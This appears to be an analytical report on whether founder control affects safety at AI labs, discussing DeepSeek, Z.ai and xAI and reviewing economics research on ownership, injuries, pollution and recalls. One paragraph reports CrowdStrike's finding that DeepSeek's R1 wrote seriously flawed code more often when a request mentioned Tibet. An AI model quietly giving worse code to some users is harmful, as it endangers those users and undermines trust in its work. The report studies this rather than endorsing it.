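In April 2026 CAISI tested V4 Pro, the strongest model in DeepSeek's current line. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts it about eight months behind the frontier. According to Digital Today, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas and ranked the model as the most capable from China, at about the level of GPT-5. The tests measured ability, so they do not show whether DeepSeek has fixed R1's weaknesses. The eight-month gap suggests how long the world has to prepare. If it held, an ability that a closed lab first released behind filters in April could be free to download by December.

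### Rules, chips and national expectations

China, unlike the United States, requires companies to have a chatbot assessed and registered before they offer it to the public, so DeepSeek's silence about safety doesn't mean it skips testing. Under a 2024 standard, developers should keep at least 2,000 test questions. The model must answer at least 90% of a sample acceptably and refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer, the same refusal rate that xAI set for itself in 2025. The results go only to regulators. Many of the questions concern politics, and a model can pass while remaining easy to jailbreak. The rules cover services offered in China but not weights downloaded abroad.

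Censorship may make a model less safe. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time for ordinary requests and 27% of the time when the request mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected that the difference was an unintended effect of political training. Liang's votes in the company give him no say over the rules behind that training.

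A chip shortage could explain some of the missing safety tests. Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger companies, and ChinaTalk reports that Liang spoke of acquiring "some noncompliant chips". Retraining a model to remove its refusals, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Inkling, takes computing time that the lab could spend on research. But Cisco's test reportedly cost less than $50, so the shortage does not explain why the R1 paper contained no safety results.

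The government has other ways to influence the lab. It has restricted foreign travel by DeepSeek's staff, and 刘 reports that state-owned investors supplied 27% of the second round. DigiChina's *Forum* on a 2026 speech by Xi Jinping cites reports that Beijing might limit access to Chinese open models. If it does, Liang could no longer decide alone whether to publish weights, even with 99.6% of the votes. Beijing could impose such limits for safety or to deny foreigners an advantage.

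### A Chinese lab with ordinary investors

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, works under the same rules and shortages as DeepSeek but raised its money from many venture and state investors, and its shares trade in Hong Kong. In 2024 it signed the safety commitments in Seoul, which DeepSeek did not sign. Its paper on GLM-4.5, published within weeks of the model's release in July 2025, included results from a safety test of 11,435 multiple-choice questions. That is better than R1's first paper, although a model that can pick the safe answer from a list may still give a dangerous one when asked directly.

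Zhipu, which has ordinary investors, scored only slightly higher than DeepSeek in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 index. Zhipu got 0.62 points and DeepSeek 0.37, both an F. Anthropic led with 2.64, and xAI got 1.23 and a D. The index relies heavily on public documents, which puts companies that report mainly to Chinese regulators at a disadvantage, but this applies to both Zhipu and DeepSeek.

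Like xAI, DeepSeek was late with its safety documents, and either founder could have insisted on publishing sooner. But DeepSeek has had no close parallel to the failures that came from xAI's pursuit of users. Musk pushed xAI to keep people talking to Grok, while DeepSeek put so little effort into its consumer products that it considered closing them. Those failures at xAI therefore seem to come more from Musk's priorities, and perhaps from xAI's need to impress investors, than from founder control itself. These two possible causes are hard to separate because Liang differed from Musk in temperament and also had no outside investors to impress until June 2026.

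## What studies of founder-led and controlled companies show about risk

Musk's lab and DeepSeek differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show what founder control does by itself. Economists have studied how ownership relates to profits, workplace injuries, product recalls and pollution at thousands of companies in other industries. Few of these studies single out founders. Most look at related groups, such as family-controlled companies, private companies or companies with supervoting shares.

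### Why simple comparisons mislead

Founders tend to keep control of unusual companies, and investors tend to grant extra votes to founders they consider exceptional, as Murati's investors did. Because of this selection problem, any difference in accident rates between dual-class companies and others may be due to their industry, their age or the founder's talent rather than the founder's extra votes.

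An invented example shows how large the error can be. Dangerous industries have 6 injuries per 100 workers and safe industries have 2, whoever is in charge. Founders control 60 of the 100 companies in dangerous industries and 20 of the 100 in safe ones, and all the companies are the same size. The founder-controlled companies then average

(60 × 6 + 20 × 2) / 80 = 5

injuries per 100 workers, while the others average

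(40 × 6 + 80 × 2) / 120 ≈ 3.3.

Founders appear to cause 50% more injuries although they make no difference at all.

Comparing companies within the same industry would solve the problem in this example, but it would not account for unrecorded differences, such as the founder's character. Researchers can also follow one company or factory over time and see what happens when its owner or finances change. The most convincing studies use an event, such as a new law or an owner's death, that changed a company's situation for reasons unrelated to its safety.

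Such events are scarce because control rarely changes hands. *Controlled Firms, Preferences, and Carbon Emissions* (Dyck, Lins and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the largest companies in Germany, France, Britain and Italy. In a typical year, fewer than 1% of the family-controlled companies became widely held, with no single controlling owner.

Selection may also explain why economists still disagree about whether founders are good for profits. *Til Death Do Us Part* (2022) cites many papers in which companies with founder chief executives did better than others and several in which they did worse.

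### Financial risk

A founder with nearly all their wealth in one company has a strong reason to protect it. Faccio, Marchica and Mura (2011) tested this in *Large Shareholder Diversification and Corporate Risk-Taking*, using data on 46,691 private and listed European companies. The largest shareholder held about 64% of the votes on average and could usually decide how much risk the company took. The researchers measured risk by how much a company's return on assets (operating profit divided by total assets) varied over at least five years, compared with similar companies in the same country.

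Companies took less risk when their main owner had few other investments. Owners at the 75th percentile of diversification held shares in nine times as many companies as owners at the 25th, and returns at the companies where they were the main owner were about 7.5% more volatile. Average volatility was 5.4 percentage points, so the difference was only about 0.4 points.

Cautious people may buy into cautious companies, which would produce the same pattern. To test for this, Faccio and colleagues looked at successions. Heirs usually had less diversified holdings than the owners they replaced, and their companies then took less risk. Heirs may also be more timid than the people who built the business, so the test isn't perfect, but the paper's other tests gave similar results. For example, when an owner bought another company, the companies they already held started taking more risk.

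This research suggests that a founder who funds a lab from a concentrated fortune will run it more conservatively than one who has diversified. Supervoting shares make it easier to diversify. In *Large shareholder diversification, corporate risk taking*, Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka studied companies that introduced unequal voting rights, which let the dominant shareholders sell much of their stake and stay in charge. Companies whose insiders sold a lot of stock invested more and became more focused.

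More investment helps shareholders only if the company spends the money well. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) compared American dual-class companies from 1994 to 2002 by the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the profits. As the gap widened, the company's cash became less valuable to outside shareholders, the chief executive earned more, and managers more often made acquisitions that destroyed value. But insiders choose how much stock to sell, and if they sell most when prospects are poor, some of these bad results would have happened anyway.

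The law also affects how much risk companies take. *Corporate Governance and Risk-Taking* (John, Litov and Yeung, 2008) compared countries and found that companies took more risk and grew faster where investors were better protected. One possible reason is that insiders who can easily take private benefits avoid bold projects that might endanger those benefits. Countries with strong investor protection differ from others in many ways, but the result also held in a sample of American companies alone. According to Faccio and colleagues, the study found no significant link between risk-taking and the size of the largest owner's stake.

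Founders seem to be unusually confident. *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) compared founders with hired chief executives at the large, medium-sized and small American companies in the S&P 1500. The founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in calls with investors, and they were more likely to issue earnings forecasts that proved too high. They also held on to more stock options than was reasonable, and investors seemed unaware of the bias, according to Outlook Business' *Disposable confidence*.

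Founders' overconfidence probably leads them to start companies, rather than resulting from running them. This distinction hardly matters for predicting what a founder-controlled lab will do, since an overconfident person is in charge either way. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because taking away a founder's votes would not make the founder less confident, though it would let someone else correct the founder's mistakes.

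An overconfident founder with an undiversified fortune could be cautious in some ways and bold in others. Nishikawa (2020), in *Three Essays on Risks of Firms Led by Founder-CEOs*, found roughly this among S&P 1500 companies. Founder-led companies had higher operational risk, which comes from the business itself, but lower financial risk, which comes mostly from debt. A founder may refuse to borrow because debt looks dangerous, yet risk the company on a product they feel sure will work. *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?*, a survey of Chinese chief executives, also found that founders took more risks than hired managers, and attributed this to overconfidence.

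None of this is direct evidence about safety, because volatile profits can come from careful decisions. A lab that held back a model for a year would have unusually uneven revenue, while one that released every model on schedule might look stable until an accident. A founder whose whole fortune is in one lab may also see falling behind as the greatest danger to the lab, and so consider a quick release the cautious choice.

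### Tight money, earnings targets and injuries

Workplace safety is a closer parallel to safety testing at a lab. Training, maintenance and inspections take money and time now, and the benefit is fewer accidents later. A manager can cut them without investors noticing for a long time.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates were higher at companies with more debt. Rates also rose when a company's cash flow fell unexpectedly and dropped when it improved. Badly run companies might have both large debts and many injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw followed the same workplaces over time and used changes in cash flow that were plausibly unrelated to how well managers looked after safety. These changes affected injury rates more at indebted companies. They found that a company's value fell substantially as its injury rate rose, so cutting safety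 often cost companies more than it saved.

Lenders can add to the pressure. Loan contracts usually contain covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a certain level. If a company breaks one, its lenders gain more say over its business, even if its founder controls the shareholder vote. According to *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), workplace safety tends to get worse afterwards because creditors push for lower costs.

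Listed companies also face pressure from earnings forecasts. eBay's shares once fell 22% after it missed analysts' quarterly forecast by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). To see whether such targets harm workers, Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that met or just beat forecasts, often after straining to do so, with those that missed or comfortably beat them.

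Caskey and Ozel's sample covered 868 companies and more than 35,000 annual reports from individual workplaces. About 1 in 24 workers suffered an injury or illness at companies that met or narrowly beat the profit forecast, compared with 1 in 27 at the rest, which makes the rate 12.5% higher. OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* reports a gap of 5% to 15% after controlling for other differences between companies. Caskey and Ozel also found heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending at these companies, which may explain the higher injury rate. But a sudden rise in orders could also increase workloads and lift profits just past the forecast, even if no manager was trying to meet it.

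UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes a study that left out regulated companies, whose operations already had outside oversight. Its result is therefore a little more relevant to AI labs in the United States, where no agency has to approve a model before release.

Managers who fear for their jobs may also cut corners. Kang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Managerial Career Concerns and Corporate Environmental Policies*, studied the effects of a legal doctrine that American state courts adopted at different times. The doctrine makes it harder for executives to move to a competitor, on the grounds that they would inevitably reveal trade secrets, so losing a job becomes more damaging. After a state adopted the doctrine, companies based there released more toxic chemicals. The increase coincided with better financial results and was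 largest where chief executives were most at risk of dismissal.

This is some of the best evidence for the argument that founder control makes a lab safer, because a founder with most of the votes has no such fear. The courts' decisions might have coincided with other changes in those states, but they came in different years, so a single national event is unlikely to explain the pattern.

A founder's fortune relieves one of these pressures, cash shortages, and voting control removes another, the fear of dismissal. But a founder who wants to sell shares, pay staff in stock or earn a performance award still has reasons to care about the share price.

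### Ownership and harm to other people

Owners differ in how much harm they will accept, even without financial pressure. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) compares greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016 at American listed companies, private companies owned by private equity funds, and independent private companies.

Independent private companies emitted about 33% less than comparable listed ones, after adjusting for industry, state, size, debt and other differences. Among the largest emitters, which were mainly power producers, the gap was 72%. Independent private companies were also less likely to be penalized by the Environmental Protection Agency, though this result was weaker when Shive and Forster matched each private company with one similar listed company. Companies with private equity owners were not clearly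 different from listed ones.

The result depends heavily on the adjustments, because without them the listed companies emitted less per dollar of revenue than the independent ones. The independent companies also had very different kinds of owners. Some belonged to farmers or to their own customers, and a cooperative's members may breathe the air near its power station. The study is therefore weak evidence about companies controlled by one rich person.

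It does suggest that staying off the stock market is not enough if the owners plan to sell. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab have venture investors who will eventually want to sell their stakes, so in this respect the two labs are closer to the private equity group. Before June 2026, DeepSeek was closer to the independent companies.

#### What happens when ownership spreads out

Coal mines allow a cleaner comparison, because they all sell much the same product and report accidents and violations to the same federal agency. Chen and Wittry (2026), in *Production and Externalities*, looked at what happened when American mines moved between concentrated private ownership and the dispersed ownership of a listed company. Going public went with 11% more production and 33% more safety violations. Violations per tonne of coal therefore rose by about 20%:

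1.33 / 1.11 ≈ 1.20.

The increase began in the year of the change. It was concentrated in companies where ownership became most dispersed and in those that relied more on bonuses. Chen and Wittry's explanation is that managers are harder to monitor without a large owner paying close attention, so companies tie their pay to output, which leads managers to push the mines for more production.

Owners choose when to list and may do so when they already plan to expand, so Chen and Wittry also studied an event that companies did not choose. In the mid-2010s, California's legislature and Norway's finance ministry made two large public funds, CalPERS and Norges Bank Investment Management, sell their shares in producers of thermal coal, which power stations burn. The orders did not cover the coal that steelmakers use. Production intensity and safety violations then rose only at the thermal coal companies,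 which also raised the profit targets for managers' bonuses. But thermal coal had other problems in those years, including competition from natural gas, that might have led companies to neglect safety even if the funds had not sold.

The study's apparent support for concentrated ownership comes from companies where owners were watching hired managers. At a founder-run lab, the main owner and the main manager are often the same person. Founder control may therefore stop a department head from skipping a test to earn a bonus, but leave nobody to stop the founder from skipping it. Musk's award at SpaceX ties a large part of his pay to market value and computing capacity, the kind of incentive that Chen and Wittry blame for the violations.

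In other workplaces, however, Claire Liang, Yaxuan Qi and colleagues found fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones, and linked this to closer attention from the media and regulators. Federal inspectors watched coal mines whether or not their owners were listed, so a listing probably added less scrutiny there than elsewhere. If that explains why the findings differ, SpaceX's listing could improve the lab's safety a little by making its failures more visible.

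#### Boards that can object

In 2003, the two main American stock exchanges began requiring listed companies to fill at least half of their board seats with independent directors. *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), by Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang, compares companies that had to change their boards with companies that did not. Legal Dive reported that workplace injuries fell by 9% at companies that switched to an independent board, and that the likelihood of breaking federal safety rules fell by 17%.

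A rule imposed on companies provides much better evidence than a comparison of boards they chose themselves. But companies without independent directors in 2003 were already unusual, and other corporate reforms took effect around the same time. The finding is unfavourable to founder control because controlled companies are exempt from the requirement that seems to have helped. An independent board that a founder can replace might also achieve less than the boards in this study.

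Shareholders' attention also seems to matter. In a doctoral thesis, Zhang (2025) found more injuries at companies whose shareholders were distracted, especially where governance was weak. Shive and Forster found lower emissions at listed companies with larger boards and more mutual fund ownership. They found no link between emissions and two common takeover defences, which suggests that protecting managers from investors does not by itself make a company cleaner. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that such protection might help, so the value of managers' job security remains uncertain.

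#### Owners with a conscience

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that a widely held company will tend to pollute even if its shareholders dislike pollution, because a buyer could take it over and raise profits by polluting. A controlling owner doesn't have to worry about takeovers and can follow their conscience. This argument is nearly the same as the one that founder control lets a lab be careful, and Dyck and colleagues tested it directly.

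One study compared the 2023 carbon emissions of 3,769 companies in 35 countries. Of these companies, 55% had a controlling owner, usually a family. The study measured how much each family cared about the environment by using AI models to search public information about its donations, campaigning, membership of environmental groups, private investments and support for environmental policies. This measure excluded how clean the family's own company was.

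| Companies compared with widely held ones | Difference in emissions |
|---|---|
| Families with weak environmental preferences | About 20% higher |
| Families with strong environmental preferences | No clear difference |
| All family companies, where cutting emissions is expensive | 20–40% higher |
| Families with strong preferences, where cutting emissions is cheaper | 35% lower direct emissions, but no clear difference once purchased energy is included |

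Owners' values mattered mostly when they were bad. Dyck and colleagues suggest that controlling owners also use company money for their own benefit, which leaves less for cleaner equipment. The result partly supports the idea that founder control widens the spread of outcomes. Some controlled companies polluted much more than average and others somewhat less, so most of the extra spread was on the harmful side.

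The data cover only one year, so they don't show the same company under different owners. Families who care little about the environment may have bought or kept dirtier businesses, even within the same industry. The sample also excludes the United States and China, where the founder-controlled labs are.

A large owner's self-interest may do little to limit the harm a company causes. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* (Kwok, Spiro and van Benthem, 2025), a theoretical paper, predicts that companies will pollute more when their decisive shareholder has a larger stake. A large owner pays much of the cost of prevention but gets the same clean air as everyone else, as Knowledge at Wharton explains in *How a Firm's Ownership Structure Dictates Its Pollution Footprint*.

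In simplified form, a company can spend *C* to prevent harm worth *B* to a population of *N* people, who all benefit equally. An owner with a fraction *e* of the company pays *eC* and receives *B*/*N*, so the owner gains only if

*B* > *eN* × *C*.

For a tiny shareholder with *e* = 1/*N*, this becomes *B* > *C*, which is the right rule for society. For an owner with 20% of a company in a country of 330 million people, the benefit would have to be 66 million times the cost. Such an owner will pay only out of concern for others, or because a court or a customer would otherwise make them pay.

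Selling shares lowers *e*, so in this model a founder who sells some becomes slightly more willing to protect the public. In the earlier example of a delayed release, selling had the opposite effect because the delay increased the company's profit, which matters less to a founder with a small stake. When a founder has few shares but many votes, other shareholders bear most of the cost of the founder's decisions, whether to be cautious or to release first.

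In practice, that freedom does not seem to have benefited the public much. In *Excess insider control and corporate social responsibility*, Forst, Chavez and colleagues (2021) found that dual-class companies whose insiders had more control relative to their economic stake performed worse on social responsibility, mainly towards employees and local communities. Social responsibility ratings depend partly on what a company publishes, so a secretive company can score badly without doing more harm. Even so, this study and the work of Masulis and colleagues suggest that a founder's voting control is more worrying when the founder has little money at stake.

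#### Recalls and product safety

Evidence on product safety is more favorable to founders. In *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) studied makers of medicines, medical devices and other products regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies where stock options made up more of the chief executive's pay later had more product recalls. Options reward a rising share price, but their holder loses nothing further once the price falls below a set level, which encourages risk-taking. The link was weaker when the chief executive was a founder or had been in the job a long time.

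The difference may arise because founders usually also own many ordinary shares, which lose value after a scandal. The study shows only that options seem to affect founders less, not that founders have fewer recalls overall. Recall counts are also an unreliable measure of safety, as they were for Tesla.

*I did it again* (Kashmiri and Brower, 2016) argued that families and managers with large stakes care more about product quality, so their companies have fewer crises over harmful products. It found that higher managerial ownership was associated with more emphasis on quality, according to Smith School of Business' *Product Harm Management Before the Harm*. Younger and smaller companies also had fewer such crises. Founder-led companies are often young and small, so a study that ignored age and size would make founder leadership look safer than it is.

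Family companies also face fewer lawsuits from customers, but suffer more when something goes wrong, according to IESE's *When trust breaks down*. In these cases the injured people are the company's own customers, who can sue or buy elsewhere. A lab has a similar reason to protect its paying users, but less reason to protect a stranger whom one of them attacks.

### What carries over to AI labs

The findings about financial pressure probably apply best to AI labs. A lab can cut safety tests just as a factory can cut maintenance, and a lab about to run out of money has a stronger motive to do so than a company a cent short of its earnings forecast. Several researchers found the same general effect in different data, and some of them used events outside the companies' control. A founder's fortune or a well-funded parent company should therefore make a lab somewhat more careful than if it had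 to raise money every year.

But the effect may be modest. Injuries were 5–15% higher in periods when companies met or just beat a forecast. If a quarter of all periods are like that, removing the pressure to meet forecasts would lower the long-run injury rate by only about 1% to 4%. Safety practice differs between labs by far more than this. A founder free of investor pressure can test more but may not want to. DeepSeek, for instance, had no outside investors to satisfy when it released R1 without publishing any safety results.

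Research on owners' values also applies to AI labs, though less certainly. Dyck and colleagues found that good intentions made little difference where cutting emissions was expensive. Holding back a frontier model is very expensive when competitors release theirs, so even a founder who sincerely cares about safety may release it anyway. Coal mines and factories also face nothing quite like the race to build the most capable AI. After losing a month, a mine can still dig up the coal, but a lab may have lost customers and researchers for good.

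The largest gap in the evidence concerns rare catastrophes. If ordinary companies had one catastrophe in 10,000 workplace-years and founder control doubled that rate, we would expect 1.75 catastrophes at ordinary companies and 3.5 at founder-controlled ones in a sample of 35,000 workplace-years split equally between them. Caskey and Ozel's sample was about that size. A difference that small could easily be chance, so even a doubling of the danger would go unnoticed. Four labs observed over a few years provide far too little data for this kind of comparison.

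The undiversified owners in Faccio and colleagues' sample were careful because a bad year could cost them much of their wealth. That incentive is limited in a rare catastrophe, because a founder's stake can't fall below zero. An accident that bankrupts the company costs the founder the same amount whether it does $1 trillion or $10 trillion of harm. A catastrophe that endangered everyone would endanger the founder too, which is a real reason to be careful, but an overconfident founder may not believe it could happen.

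Smaller failures can sometimes warn of a larger one. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Chen and Wittry report that in the two years before the explosion, output per miner-hour rose dramatically and the mine accumulated nearly 1,700 safety violations and more than $3 million in fines, roughly $1,800 per violation. The fines were evidently too small to change the behaviour of the mine's owner, Massey Energy, a listed company. Anyone who read the inspection reports could have seen the mine was dangerous. AI labs have no comparable inspectors, so outsiders might not learn of a similar series of small failures at a lab.
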